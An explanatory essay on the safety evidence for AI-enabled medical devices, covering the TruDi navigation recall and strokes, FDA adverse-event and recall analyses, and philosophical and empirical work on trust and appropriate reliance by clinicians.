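The 2023 recall is the strongest evidence against TruDi's software. TruDi had AI at the time, and its software showed surgeons the wrong location when they used a curette, a scraping instrument. The company warned that the error could lead to a leak of cerebrospinal fluid, impaired vision or damage to the base of the skull. The FDA gave the cause as "Software Design Change," and hospitals had to stop using the curette with the system until they had installed version 2.3.2.

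This finding does not show that the AI caused the fault. The fault affected only one type of instrument, the curette. A mislabelled artery would appear in the wrong place with every instrument, so the software probably had the wrong geometry stored for the curette. But the public record does not describe the design change, and programmers might have made it while working on the AI features. The FDA can also revise its finding until the recall ends.

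These recalls are poor evidence of what caused the two strokes. Ralph's lawyer cited a voluntary recall, presumably the one from 2023, to the Texas court as one reason to suspect the AI. But that recall concerned a curette, and the reported injuries to Ralph and Fernihough happened during balloon procedures. The lot codes of the suction instruments appear to be dates between August and October 2023, which would be after both operations. The adapter recall is harder to rule out because the public notice does not include sale dates for the affected parts or list the operations that used them.

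### Which FDA clearance covered the AI?

It is unclear whether the FDA reviewed the AI features before surgeons began using them. The agency cleared version 2 of TruDi in January 2020, twenty months before the AI features launched, based on bench tests, simulated use and cadaver tests, with no clinical data. The next known clearance, for version 3, came in July 2023. By then TruSeg and TruPath had been on the market for almost two years, and both strokes had happened.

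Automatic labelling was probably already part of the version 2 series, because version 3 added manual editing of the segmentation, and surgeons need an existing segmentation to edit. The recall also suggests this, since the FDA filed the fault in version 2.3.1 under the January 2020 clearance. Acclarent may therefore have added the AI as an update to a device that was already cleared. This can be legal, because US rules require a new 510(k) for an update only if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness or makes a major change to the intended use. The manufacturer makes the first judgement about whether an update meets that test.

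Ralph's lawyers did not know the answer either. Walker notes that during the Texas proceedings, Acclarent's lawyer offered an affidavit that would name the AI's supplier and include information about whether the FDA had approved its inclusion. The affidavit might settle the question, but its contents are not public.

The version 3 clearance doesn't help much in judging the AI. The bench tests and simulation behind it can show whether the tip appears in the right place. The engineers also ran functional tests of the software, which may have covered the labelling in some form, but the summary that Innolitics publishes doesn't describe any comparison between the software's labels and an expert's. The FDA required no clinical data for this version either.

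Acclarent's 2021 announcement has a similar gap. For TruDi's "consistent accuracy," it cited instructions for use from November 2018, almost three years before the AI features went on sale.

### Did the errors cause the injuries?

Even if the screen showed an instrument in the wrong place, the error caused an injury only if the surgeon acted on the display and a correct display would have prevented the injury. Surgeons also watch through an endoscope, know the anatomy and may feel resistance from bone. Damage to the carotid artery is a rare but long-known complication of sinus surgery, and it also happens in operations without navigation.

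Ralph's own petition listed three possible causes of her injury: negligence by the surgeon, negligence by the doctor who monitored her nerves during the operation, or a defect in the TruDi navigation system, particularly in its use of AI. Her lawyer then told the court that the monitoring company's representative had testified that everything seemed to be working properly. If that is correct, the monitoring is a less likely cause, but the testimony doesn't show whether the surgeon or the device caused the injury.

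The most suggestive evidence is the lawyer's statement that, according to Dean's records, the surgeon "had no idea he was anywhere near the carotid artery." He might not have known because TruDi showed the balloon somewhere safe. But he might also have misread a correct position, been looking elsewhere, or seen the tip in the right place on a screen that did not label the artery. The statement is also a lawyer's description of records that Reuters could not see.

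The two strokes are also weaker evidence together than they first appear, because the operations had the same surgeon, Dean, and the same type of procedure as well as the same device. We can't tell from these two cases which of these mattered, and they aren't evidence that Dean was at fault. A comparison with other surgeons who used the same version of TruDi for the same procedure would be much more informative.

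The public evidence makes it plausible that TruDi's navigation contributed to some of the reported injuries. The recalls confirm that parts of the system could put a tip in the wrong place, and the injury reports describe that kind of error. The evidence that the machine learning in particular contributed is weak, since it consists mainly of timing and allegations whose supporting documents are sealed.

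### What evidence would settle it

The easiest evidence to collect would be the number of operations per month. Integra could then compare the rate of problems before and after each hospital installed the AI software. Comparing hospitals with and without the software over the same months would be better, because publicity and the change of owner would affect both groups.

Investigators would also need to know the software version and feature settings used in each operation where an injury was reported, but MAUDE has no fields for them. Acclarent launched TruSeg and TruPath as a software package and described TruSeg as something a surgeon can apply to a scan. An operation in 2022 or 2023 may therefore not have used AI, even though Reuters counts it in the period after AI was added.

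The best way to test a single case would be to run the patient's scan, registration data and recorded sensor signals through the same software version twice, once with the AI features on and once with them off. A scan taken after the injury could show where the artery was damaged, and so roughly where the instrument must have been.

| Displayed position of the tip | Labels and alerts | Likely source of the error |
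|---|---|---|
| Wrong with the AI on and off | Right | Tracking, registration or calibration |
| Wrong only with the AI on | Right or wrong | The AI features, or the way they interact with other code |
| Right | Artery mislabelled, or an expected alert missing | The AI's labelling |
| Right | Right | Something other than the navigation system |

A replay could distinguish an AI error from a tracking error, which more MAUDE reports cannot do. It would not show where the surgeon was looking or what he would have done with a correct display. Investigators would need the endoscope's video and the surgeon's testimony for that.

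It is doubtful that anyone can still do this for the two strokes. According to the comparison table in the 2023 filing, version 2 could not archive patient data. Version 3 introduced archiving two months after Fernihough's operation and more than a year after Ralph's. Unless the workstations or the hospitals kept other records, the signals needed for a replay may no longer exist.

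## What the reports on AI devices show as a whole

A large collection of reports might show where AI devices tend to fail, even though the TruDi reports can't establish what went wrong in any one operation. Between 2021 and October 2025, the FDA received at least 1,401 reports about devices on its AI list, according to a Reuters count. At least 115 of them, about 8%, mention a problem with software, algorithms or programming.

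The software may have been at fault in many of the other 92%, because reporters don't always suspect it or name it. And the AI didn't necessarily fail in the 115 reports, since most of the code in a medical device is ordinary code. Learning more requires reading and sorting the reports, which a few research teams have done.

### Where the recorded problems began

The most careful classification covers 266 reports from January 2015 to October 2021. The researchers took 508 products from published lists of AI devices and searched MAUDE for each one. They then checked the FDA documents and marketing material of every device that turned up to confirm that it used machine learning, which left 25 devices. Two researchers read each report independently and decided where the problem began.

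| Where the problem began | Reports | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data reaching the device | 218 | 82% | A scan stops halfway, or the image has artefacts |
| The device's own processing | 28 | 11% | The software calculates too high an insulin dose |
| Settings and handling | 11 | 4% | A stray click moves the target for radiotherapy |
| Use against the instructions | 7 | 3% | A patient checks for a heart attack with a device that cannot detect one |
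| Output | 1 | under 1% | The screen freezes |

The published categories add up to 265. In 25 of the reports (9%), the main problem was that an algorithm returned a wrong or inaccurate result.

The 82% is less informative than it looks because a single model of mammography machine accounts for 184 of the 266 reports. Most of those are about mechanical failures, such as detached parts or a scanner arm that moved by itself. Moving machinery struck three patients, which is a real danger but has nothing to do with machine learning. Algorithm errors could make up as much as 30% of the other 82 reports.

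Forty-three reports described harm to a patient. Harm was about four times as common when the problem was in how someone used the device (10 of 18 reports) as when it was in the device itself (33 of 248). The researchers concluded that use problems are more likely to hurt people. That may be right, but the reporting rules could produce the same pattern. A company must report a broken scanner that hurt nobody if the same failure might hurt someone next time. A user who enters a wrong setting and corrects it right away usually has nothing to report, so use errors may reach MAUDE mainly when they harm someone.

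### A few products supply most of the reports

*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. Two products accounted for 594 of them (63%): a bioMérieux system that identifies microbes in patients' samples by mass spectrometry, and DarioHealth's home blood glucose monitor.

According to the paper, fewer than five devices account for over 98% of the reports on AI devices, compared with about 85% for devices without AI. But in the paper's own table, the four product types with the most reports account for 776 of the 943 reports, or 82%, so no four devices could account for 98%. Reports on AI devices are certainly concentrated, but it is doubtful that they are more concentrated than reports on other devices.

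Babic and colleagues attribute many of the Dario reports to user error, such as using an expired test strip. Some companies also report more diligently than others. According to *Is post-market surveillance of AI devices working?*, an analysis by the British consultancy Hardian Health, the maker of RayStation, a radiotherapy planning program, reported small issues to the FDA more than 90 times. The WAVE platform, which lets hospital staff monitor patients remotely, had only two reports, both about an emergency alert that failed to reach the people it was meant for.

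Even the most serious category, death, is unreliable. Two of the 943 reports record a death, and both patients used the Dario monitor. The company later established that one death was unrelated to the device. In the other case, the user's husband said she had many health problems and did not indicate that the device was involved.

Reports on AI devices also omit basic facts more often than reports on all devices do. The date of the event is missing from 32% of them, compared with 22% overall, and the reporter's occupation from 30%, compared with 13%. None of the 943 AI reports gives the location of the event, though few MAUDE reports on any device do. An AI device can perform well in one group of patients and badly in another, so a report that leaves out the setting omits one of the likelier explanations for the problem.

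### Why the totals disagree

A fourth count covered the 691 AI devices that the FDA had cleared by July 2023 and found 489 reports about only 36 of them. Of these reports, 458 were of malfunctions, 30 of injuries and one of a death.

| Devices searched | Reports found | Reports cover |
|---|---|---|
| 508 candidates, of which 25 had relevant reports and confirmed machine learning | 266 | January 2015 to October 2021 |
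| 691 on the FDA's list | 489 | Up to November 2024 |
| 823 on the FDA's list | 943 | 2010 to 2023 |
| 1,357 on the FDA's list | At least 1,401 | 2021 to October 2025 |

The different dates explain some of this, but a bigger reason is that the teams disagreed on which devices count as AI. The analysis of 266 reports excluded blood glucose meters because the FDA documents showed no machine learning in them. The meters only supply readings that a separate program may analyse. In the count by Babic and colleagues, a glucose monitor accounts for 29% of the reports. The mammography machine seems to be largely missing from their sample, since it had 184 reports by 2021 and the third-largest product type in their table has only 101.

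Regulators' databases don't help much in identifying which devices use AI. Ong, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence*, found that most of them do not tag devices as AI. The FDA keeps a separate list of AI devices by hand, but its threshold for including a device is unclear. When Ong and colleagues checked the documents behind some entries, they doubted whether those devices belonged on the list. In many countries the manufacturer decides whether to describe its product as AI, and it may have commercial reasons to do so.

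The studies also matched reports to devices differently. The study of 691 devices used clearance numbers. The study of 266 reports also used company and product names, because it found that few reports were linked to a clearance number. A search by number alone will miss many reports, which may be why the 691 devices yielded only 489.

### What recalls add

Recalls avoid some of these problems, because a company has acknowledged a fault. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) reports that a November 2024 search of the FDA's recall database for 950 AI devices found 182 recalls of 60 devices. The companies attributed 109 of the recalls to diagnostic or measurement errors and 44 to delayed or lost function. A spokesperson for the US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it could not confirm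 these numbers.

The finding that drew the most attention was that 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, about double the figure for all 510(k) devices. This is a share of recalls, not the rate at which devices were recalled. Only 3.4% of the 950 devices had a recall in their first year.

The comparison with other devices is also a little unfair because many AI devices are new, and one on sale for 18 months cannot yet have had a recall in its third year. But estimates that allow for the devices' different ages still show more first recalls early on. The share of devices with at least one recall rose by 3.4 percentage points in the first year, by 3.1 over the next two years, and by 1.7 over the two after that.

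Recall counts also differ between studies. The study of 691 devices found 113 recalls of 40 devices and attributed 75% of the recalls to software. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a count of 43 recalled devices out of 903, taken from *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (2025). Lee and colleagues found 60 recalled devices out of 950, which is 17 more in a sample only 47 devices larger. So many of the extra devices are unlikely to have had recalls, so the gap probably comes mostly from when and how each team matched recalls to products. Lee and colleagues also counted every pairing of a recall with a device, so a single recall covering ten products would count as ten.

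Many of these recalls have no obvious connection to AI. One company recalled a scanner because its lubricating grease could leave marks on images of the head, and another recalled a device for its short battery life.

Both Lee and Ren asked whether companies recall devices more often when there is little clinical evidence behind them. In the analysis by Lee and colleagues, the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported clinical validation. The raw numbers in Ren and colleagues point the same way:

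| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 505 | 2.6% |
| No | 218 | 7.8% |
| Information missing | 180 | 7.2% |

After adjusting for other characteristics, though, Ren and colleagues estimated that missing information raised the risk of recall by a factor of 1.39, with a 95% range from 0.84 to 3.52, which is compatible with no effect. Hardware made a clearer difference. Companies recalled 12.1% of devices that combined software with hardware but only 2.1% of stand-alone programs, and the adjusted risk was about 4.5 times as high for devices with hardware. A scanner's motors, cables and batteries can fail however good its AI is. Lee and colleagues did not adjust for hardware, so it may explain some of the effect they attribute to missing validation.

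Ren and colleagues also searched MAUDE and safety notices from 18 European countries for signs of trouble before the recalls. They found no matching report or notice for 22 of the 43 recalled devices, though some reports or notices may exist under names that the search didn't catch.

### Why a missed diagnosis rarely becomes a report

Very few adverse event reports exist in the United States for ten categories of stand-alone software, which cover 244 devices, including programs that flag bleeds, fractures and suspected cancers. Hardian Health found no reports or recalls for any of them, but the table in Babic and colleagues has two reports on triage software, one of them about an injury.

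Suppose a triage program checks 100,000 head scans a year, 2% of them show a bleed, and the program catches 95% of the bleeds. It would miss 100 bleeds a year. Most misses would do little damage, since a radiologist reads every scan, but it is hard to believe that dozens of such products have caused only two events worth reporting. Hardian Health concludes that users and manufacturers are not reporting these events. It sells regulatory advice to device makers, so it has an interest in the subject, but no other explanation seems likely.

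Surgical errors are easier to notice than diagnostic ones. If a surgeon's instrument goes through the wrong bone, there may be blood or fluid within seconds, the navigation screen is still on, and everyone in the room knows which device was in use. When software misses a tumour, the screen looks the same as it does for a healthy patient, so nothing prompts anyone to look again.

A missed tumour may be found a year later, perhaps at a different hospital. To connect the error with the software, somebody would have to find the old scan, see that the tumour was already visible, and work out what the software had marked at the time. The patient's record will contain the radiologist's conclusion but may not mention the software. Labels on these devices also commonly state that the clinician remains responsible for the diagnosis. The hospital is therefore likely to record that the radiologist missed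 a tumour.

One false negative that did reach MAUDE involved HeartFlow, whose software estimates blood flow in the heart's arteries from a CT scan. A patient who had a negative result in January 2019 later developed serious chest pain. A new CT scan showed that the result had been wrong, and doctors urgently referred the patient for cardiac catheterisation. HeartFlow investigated and blamed an analyst's mistake, not the software. The reporting rule covers user error as well as faulty software, so the company seems to have been right to file the report, though Babic and colleagues think it was inaccurate to record the case as an injury. There would probably have been no report if the patient had felt well for another two years.

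A device can also mislead people without making any error. Five of the 266 reports concern people who had a heart attack while a consumer heart monitor showed a normal rhythm. The monitor detects certain irregular rhythms, and a heart attack doesn't always cause one. One of the five put off going to hospital because of the result. The manufacturer classed all five as use errors and pointed out that it tells users in the instructions that the device does not detect heart attacks. This is correct, but someone with chest pain could understandably take "normal" to mean that nothing was wrong.

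False alarms are easier to notice than misses because the clinician can look at the flagged spot and see that nothing is there. But a clinician who dismisses a false alarm has little reason to report it. Babic and colleagues describe how this could hide a product that performs badly in general. Doctors who find a triage program useless may ignore it, and then neither they nor the manufacturer will file a report.

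### Sonio Detect

Sonio Detect is a program that helps the person reading prenatal ultrasound images during the scan. According to Innolitics' *Sonio Detect* (2023), it recognises which view of the fetus an image shows, detects the anatomical structures in it and checks whether the image meets quality criteria.

A report to the FDA in June 2025 called the program's algorithm faulty. It said that the software "wrongly labels fetal structures and associates them with the wrong body parts." The report does not say that any patient was harmed. Samsung Medison, which owns Sonio Detect, told Reuters that the report "does not indicate any safety issue" and that the FDA had not asked Sonio to do anything. (A pull quote in one reposted copy of the Reuters story dates the report to June 2022. That is almost certainly a mistake, because the FDA did not clear Sonio Detect until July 25, 2023.)

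The report is unusual in attributing the error directly to the algorithm. This was probably easier because a wrong label is visible. An experienced sonographer who sees a leg labeled "arm" knows at once that the software is wrong. A less experienced one might be misled, or might trust the program's indication that a required view was complete.

Even so, the published passage is too short to show how serious the problem was. It omits how many images the software mislabelled and which version did so (the FDA had cleared a second version in April 2024). One wrong label in a thousand would be ordinary for this kind of software, while one in five would make it nearly useless. Samsung Medison's reply leaves open whether the labels were wrong at all.

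### Medtronic's LINQ heart monitors

Medtronic's LINQ implantable monitors detect abnormal heart rhythms and pauses, and use deep learning algorithms called AccuRhythm AI to reduce false alerts. Medtronic says on its website that the algorithms have greatly reduced false alerts while keeping the true ones, but acknowledges there and in its product literature that the algorithms can misclassify real abnormal rhythms and pauses.

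At least 16 reports to the FDA claimed that these monitors had failed to recognise an abnormal rhythm or a pause. None mentioned an injury. Medtronic told the FDA that "user confusion" had caused some of the incidents. It later told Reuters that it had reviewed all 16, that the device had missed only one abnormal rhythm, and that no patient was harmed. It said that some of the other incidents came from data display problems, not from the AI. The company declined to explain fully what had happened in each case.

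If Medtronic is right, counting these reports as AI failures would overstate the number of failures by a factor of 16. But Medtronic was judging its own product, and Reuters does not mention any independent check of the recordings.

A display problem can be as serious as a detection error by the AI. If the monitor detects a dangerous pause but the cardiologist can't find it on the screen, the patient is no better off than if the AI had missed it. Engineers still need to distinguish the two problems so they know what to repair.

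The AI may have made more than one mistake. The 16 reports include only cases in which somebody noticed that a rhythm was missing, perhaps because the patient had fainted or another device had recorded the rhythm.

### When a report can blame or clear the algorithm

A single device may contain several algorithms, and machine learning may do only a small part of the work. In HeartFlow's software, deep learning traces the coronary arteries on the CT scan, and a physics-based model then calculates how blood flows through them. A wrong result could come from a blurred scan, a badly traced artery, an error in the physics or a slip by an analyst, and readers can't tell which from a report that gives only the result.

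In *From model failure to system harm*, Sebin and Karaman Sebin (2026) similarly conclude that reports made after a device goes on sale show that AI devices are sometimes involved in injuries, but rarely separate the role of the AI from that of the hardware, data transfer, workflow and user. Software updates make the AI's role even harder to isolate, and 45% of the radiology AI devices in one analysis they cite had received new software versions.

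It is just as hard to show that an algorithm was not at fault. Manufacturers filed 241 of the 266 reports in the earliest study, so the recorded explanation is usually the company's own. Explanations such as "use error" and "user confusion" may be accurate, but a confusing screen is also a design fault. Some reports give no explanation. Ren and colleagues found 18 devices with reports coded as containing insufficient information, and companies had recalled nine of those devices.

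Many of the failures in these reports come from the data a device receives, what it displays or how people use it, and a better algorithm would not fix them. Failures in the algorithm itself are the least likely to appear in reports, and no one knows how many go unrecorded.

Some algorithm errors can't appear in a report on one patient, however detailed. Babic and colleagues give the example of a program that puts the chance of disease at 80% for each of 100 patients when only 30 have it. Finding this error requires comparing many predictions with their outcomes.

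Babic and colleagues therefore propose that manufacturers report to the FDA every three months on whether the training data or conditions of use have changed substantially and whether similar patients are getting similar results. They also want labels that describe the patients on whom the company tested the device, and an independent investigation before anyone reports a death or serious injury. Investigating first could delay reports that already arrive late, so the investigation might work better after filing. The quarterly reports would be more useful, but they would again depend on the manufacturer, which may not know that a hospital has started using its software on a different kind of patient.

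## What it means to trust a device, and when reliance is appropriate

A clinician usually cannot tell from a device's output alone whether the device is wrong, and neither can an investigator reading a report about the device. The clinician still has to decide whether to act on the output.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Trust is an attitude. Clinicians who trust a device expect it to perform well when its failure could harm someone. Reliance is an act. Clinicians rely on a device when they do what its output suggests, whether or not they trust it. Trustworthiness is a property of the device, and depends mainly on how dependably it does its job for the patients in question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* also treats trust as an attitude and trustworthiness as a property.

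People can rely on a device they don't trust. Suppose a surgeon touches a known landmark with a probe and finds the navigation display is three millimetres off. Then bleeding hides the anatomy, and until the surgeon controls it, the display is the best available guide to the instrument's position. The surgeon uses it, but moves slowly and checks whatever can be checked. Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) gives the example of people who keep buying food from the local shop after someone has poisoned some of it, because they have to eat.

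A user can also trust a device and still overrule it. For example, a radiologist has used a program on hundreds of chest scans and found it very good. The program then marks a spot that the radiologist recognises as a scar from an old operation. The program has no information about that operation, so the radiologist ignores the mark and trusts the program as much as before.

Trustworthiness can differ from both trust and reliance. In the earlier screening example, only one alarm in ten was right, although the device performed as specified. Staff who expected most alarms to be right might stop trusting the device and then stop responding to it, and some of the patients whose alarms they ignored would have the disease.

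Questionnaires about trust measure something different from records of what users did. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on people making decisions with AI advice. They conclude that ratings of trust do not show whether people rely on the advice in the right cases. Someone may report high trust in a system simply because it tends to agree with them.

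### The argument that nobody can trust a device

Some philosophers think that "trusting a device" is a mistake in itself. Their argument starts from Baier's distinction between trusting people and merely relying on them. Immanuel Kant kept such regular habits that his neighbours could use him as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, because they were counting only on his habits. In Baier's view, to trust people is to depend on their goodwill, and this is why they can betray us. Applied to devices, the argument has three steps:

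1. Trusting someone means being open to betrayal, and not only to disappointment.
2. Only something with motives or obligations can betray anyone.
3. A device has neither.

It follows that we can rely on a device but cannot trust it.

Hatherley's *Limits of Trust in Medical AI* (2020) applies this reasoning to medicine, but argues directly from motives and obligations, without the idea of betrayal. A burglar who has watched a homeowner leave at nine every Monday relies on her to do it again, but it would be odd to say that he trusts her. A patient with a chronic illness does trust the doctor who has looked after him for 15 years. Patients can rely on medical AI but not trust it, because it has no goodwill towards them. It cannot have obligations either, since it makes no sense to blame a program for a fatal misdiagnosis. Hatherley worries that if AI became more accurate than doctors, they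 would have to defer to it, and patients would depend on something that cannot care about them.

*Intentional machines* rejects the third step. It argues that an AI system carries its makers' intentions, so it is reasonable to ask whether those intentions suit the patient. This is true, but it may show only that we can trust or distrust the makers.

Nguyen, in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, argues instead that one kind of trust doesn't involve anyone's motives. Climbers who trust a rope have stopped asking whether it will hold. If it fails, they feel something much sharper than disappointment, and Nguyen thinks it is fair to call this "betrayal", in the sense that our memory or shaking hands can betray us. The manufacturer's goodwill is irrelevant to whether a climber should trust an old rope, which depends on what has happened to the rope since it was made.

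Andrea Ferrario, Michele Loi and Eleonora Viganò also describe trust without reference to motives, and divide it into layers. According to *Trust in Medical Artificial Intelligence*, they define "simple" trust as a willingness to rely on something without assessing it. "Reflective" trust comes after assessing how reliable it is at the task. "Paradigmatic" trust is a willingness to rely on it without further assessment, once experience has confirmed the earlier assessment. A radiologist might reach paradigmatic trust after a year of checking a program's marks against biopsy results.

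A follower of Baier could answer that Nguyen and Ferrario are describing confident reliance rather than trust. Mainz (2023), in *Medical AI*, thinks the answer hardly matters. He compares complaining that medical AI isn't trustworthy in Hatherley's sense to criticising a vintage sports car "for not loving you back." Patients and doctors mostly need to know whether the output is accurate and the performance consistent.

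Mainz seems right about the decision a clinician faces. Whether to act on a mark on a scan depends on how likely the mark is to be correct and what would happen if it were wrong, and the program's lack of goodwill affects neither. Nguyen's account is more useful in practice than Baier's here because it identifies the moment when a user stops checking, which matters a great deal when a device's errors look the same as its correct outputs.

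### Who is answerable

If Hatherley is right that a device cannot be to blame, some person or organisation has to answer for its errors. He lists the designers, the supervising clinician and the hospital as the usual candidates. Calling AI "trustworthy" can obscure this by making the device sound like a colleague who has taken responsibility for part of the work.

Kerasidou, Kerasidou and colleagues (2021), in *Before and beyond trust*, accept the distinction between trust and reliance and conclude from it that governments and companies should stop trying to persuade the public to trust medical AI. They argue that trusting it would leave people vulnerable to companies that have given them little reason for trust and may not be held accountable when things go wrong. Reliance, as they understand it, rests on predictable behaviour, which contracts, regulation and penalties can help secure. Trust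 might develop later if those arrangements work.

They also cite legal scholars who said that English law on AI in clinical decisions seemed to protect technology companies while leaving clinicians answerable for defects in the systems they chose to use. A clinician who cannot inspect the software is poorly placed to take responsibility for its defects. Five years later, Gitau (2026) still regards the question of who is at fault as unresolved in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* The fault might lie with a clinician who barely looked at the recommendation, a developer who released an overconfident model, or a hospital that installed it without safeguards.

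Patients may assume that someone is already accountable for what an AI tool reports. In interviews for *Patient Perspectives on Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Powered Tools in Prostate Cancer Diagnostics*, patients based their trust in the AI largely on good experiences with doctors and hospitals and on the accountability of health professionals. If so, a doctor who accepts every output without checking it undermines the basis for that trust.

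Hatherley also claims that a patient's trust places an obligation on the doctor. Mainz disagrees, citing a patient who refuses a life-saving transfusion and trusts the doctor to hide the option from his wife. This trust probably does not create a moral duty to keep quiet. If Mainz is right, a doctor's duty of care must come from other sources, such as the job and the law, and a doctor who uses a device still has that duty even if the patient never thought about whom to trust.

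### Four outcomes and two measures

Regardless of who is accountable, it helps to know whether clinicians follow a device's advice in the right cases. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) introduced a way to measure this. The user makes a judgement alone, sees the advice, then makes a final decision. The informative cases are those where the first judgement and the advice differ and one of them is right.

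Suppose a radiologist looks for fractures on 200 X-rays, answering yes or no, and then sees a program's answer. They agree on 160 and differ on 40. These are the 40:

| First judgement | Program's advice | What the radiologist does | Outcome | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Switches | Right switch | 18 |
| Wrong | Right | Refuses | Under-reliance | 6 |
| Right | Wrong | Refuses | Right refusal | 8 |
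| Right | Wrong | Switches | Over-reliance | 8 |

Relative AI reliance is the number of right switches divided by all the cases in which switching was right:

18 ÷ (18 + 6) = 0.75

Relative self-reliance is the number of right refusals divided by all the cases in which refusing was right:

8 ÷ (8 + 8) = 0.50

A perfect user would score 1 on both. It is easy to score 1 on just one, since a user who always accepts the advice gets 1 for relative AI reliance and 0 for relative self-reliance, and a user who never accepts it gets the reverse. A user who switched at random in 65% of disagreements would score about 0.65 and 0.35. For anyone who can't tell good advice from bad, the two scores add up to about 1, however often they switch. This radiologist's scores add up to 1.25, which suggests a limited ability to tell good advice from bad.

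Overall accuracy would barely show this. Suppose the radiologist and the program were both right in 150 of the 160 cases where they agreed, and both wrong in the other 10. The radiologist alone would be right on 166 X-rays (83%), the program alone on 174 (87%), and the radiologist with the program on 176 (88%). A radiologist who accepted every answer from the program without looking would score 87%, only one point below the 88%.

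Neither measure counts cases of agreement. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) explains that when a user's first judgement matches the advice, nobody can tell whether the user relied on the advice or just held the same view. Excluding these cases is sensible when measuring reliance, but it leaves out the 10 fractures or false alarms that both the radiologist and the AI got wrong. Those errors may be the hardest to catch in a hospital, because agreement gives the radiologist no reason to look again. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites evidence that people examine an AI's reasoning less closely when they agree with its conclusion.

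An older method counts every case in which the user ends up with the program's wrong answer as over-reliance, including the shared errors. Here, that is 18 of the program's 26 errors, or 69%. The newer measures put over-reliance at 8 of 16, or 50%. Ten of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed use the older method and ten use the newer one, so an over-reliance percentage means little unless we know how the researchers counted.

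The measures also fit some devices better than others because they require a first judgement. A radiologist can easily record one, but a surgeon watching a moving icon rarely makes a separate estimate of where the tip is. Most of the evidence comes from people with little at stake. In 20 of the 22 experiments, the participants were novices, often doing tasks unrelated to their work, so experiments on clinicians deserve more weight.

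### The hundredth case

Suppose a device is right 99 times in 100, and a clinician follows it in the one case where it is wrong. By the table above, the clinician over-relied if their own first judgement was right, but that leaves open whether they did anything wrong.

Suppose the clinician's own judgement is right 90% of the time, the question has a yes-or-no answer, and the two make their mistakes independently. Over 1,000 patients, we would expect this:

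| | Device right | Device wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician right | 891 | 9 |
| Clinician wrong | 99 | 1 |

The clinician and the device disagree about 108 patients, and the device is right about 99 of them. So if the clinician knows only that they disagree, the odds are 11 to 1 that the device is right. The clinician would make 10 errors by always following the device and 100 by always following their own judgement.

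A clinician who always follows the device would score 0 for relative self-reliance, the worst possible score, because they accept its advice in all nine cases where they should have refused it. With no other information, though, always following the device is their best policy. The score means that the clinician didn't pick out the device's errors, but it doesn't measure whether anyone in their position could have.

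For this reason, appropriate reliance has to mean following right advice and rejecting wrong advice *as far as the user can tell the two apart*. What the clinician could have noticed matters. Perhaps the image was blurred, or the result didn't fit the symptoms. Since the odds start at 11 to 1, such a warning sign justifies overruling the device only if it is more than 11 times as common in disagreements where the device is wrong as in those where it is right. A blur that appeared in 60% of the former and 2% of the latter would be 30 times as common, and the clinician should then go with their own judgement. A vague feeling that something is off would probably not be enough. (All this treats the two kinds of error as equally bad and ignores the option of a further check, both of which matter a great deal when the possible harm is serious.)

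A reasonable decision can therefore have a bad outcome, and so can justified trust. The Stanford Encyclopedia distinguishes justified trust, which rests on good evidence, from well-grounded trust, which is trust in someone who really is trustworthy.

Poorly grounded trust can also turn out well. *Trust in Medical Artificial Intelligence* describes a hypothetical patient who trusts an excellent doctor only because the doctor is a distant friend of the patient's sister-in-law. The treatment works, but the same habit could lead the patient to a charlatan next time. Similarly, a clinician who accepts a program's marks because it is quicker than looking will be right most of the time if the program is good. Nothing will seem wrong until the hospital buys a worse program or an update makes the current one less accurate.

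Adverse event reports are a poor guide to whether clinicians rely on devices too much. If a clinician relies on a device in 100 cases and one goes wrong, that case may produce a report, but the other 99 will not. A reader of that report could not tell whether the clinician was careless or unlucky.

### Why average accuracy is not enough

Calibration is the match between how much a user trusts a device and how reliable it is in the case at hand. A clinician who knows that a device is right 99% of the time, and trusts it accordingly, may still trust it far too much with patients for whom it is much less reliable.

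Suppose the device's 100 errors in 10,000 patients fall unevenly:

| | Patients | Device's errors | Device's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common anatomy | 9,800 | 40 | 99.6% |
| Unusual anatomy | 200 | 60 | 70% |
| All | 10,000 | 100 | 99% |

If the clinician is right 90% of the time in both groups, the device is more accurate than the clinician for patients with common anatomy and less accurate for those with unusual anatomy. When the two disagree about a patient with unusual anatomy, the clinician would be right about four times in five, on the same assumptions as before. Following the device for everyone leads to 100 errors. Following it only for patients with common anatomy leads to 60, of which the device makes 40 in the large group and the clinician makes 20 in the small one. To avoid the extra 40 errors, the clinician only needs to know that the device does badly with unusual anatomy.

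Gitau describes how this could happen in the diagnosis of multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, where software classifies cells in bone marrow samples. The plasma cells that determine the diagnosis may be only 1% to 15% of the cells in a sample, so a program can score well overall by classifying the other cells correctly. Even a program that is good at typical plasma cells might fail on the abnormal forms most common in aggressive disease. An average score would hide these failures, which would affect the patients for whom a correct answer matters most.

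Whether a device deserves trust can also depend on which group a patient belongs to. *Trust in Medical Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a patient from an ethnic minority who knows that a program's developers trained it only on data from other populations. That patient has good reason to distrust its diagnosis, even if the program deserves its good reputation with other patients.

Uneven errors may also make it harder for users to learn when to rely on a program. Von Felten and colleagues asked 46 people online to decide whether fictitious patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever, with help from an AI model. One version of the model was trained on balanced data and the other on data with too many dengue cases. Participants were worse at judging when to rely on the unbalanced version. This was a small study of laypeople, so it is only weak evidence about doctors.

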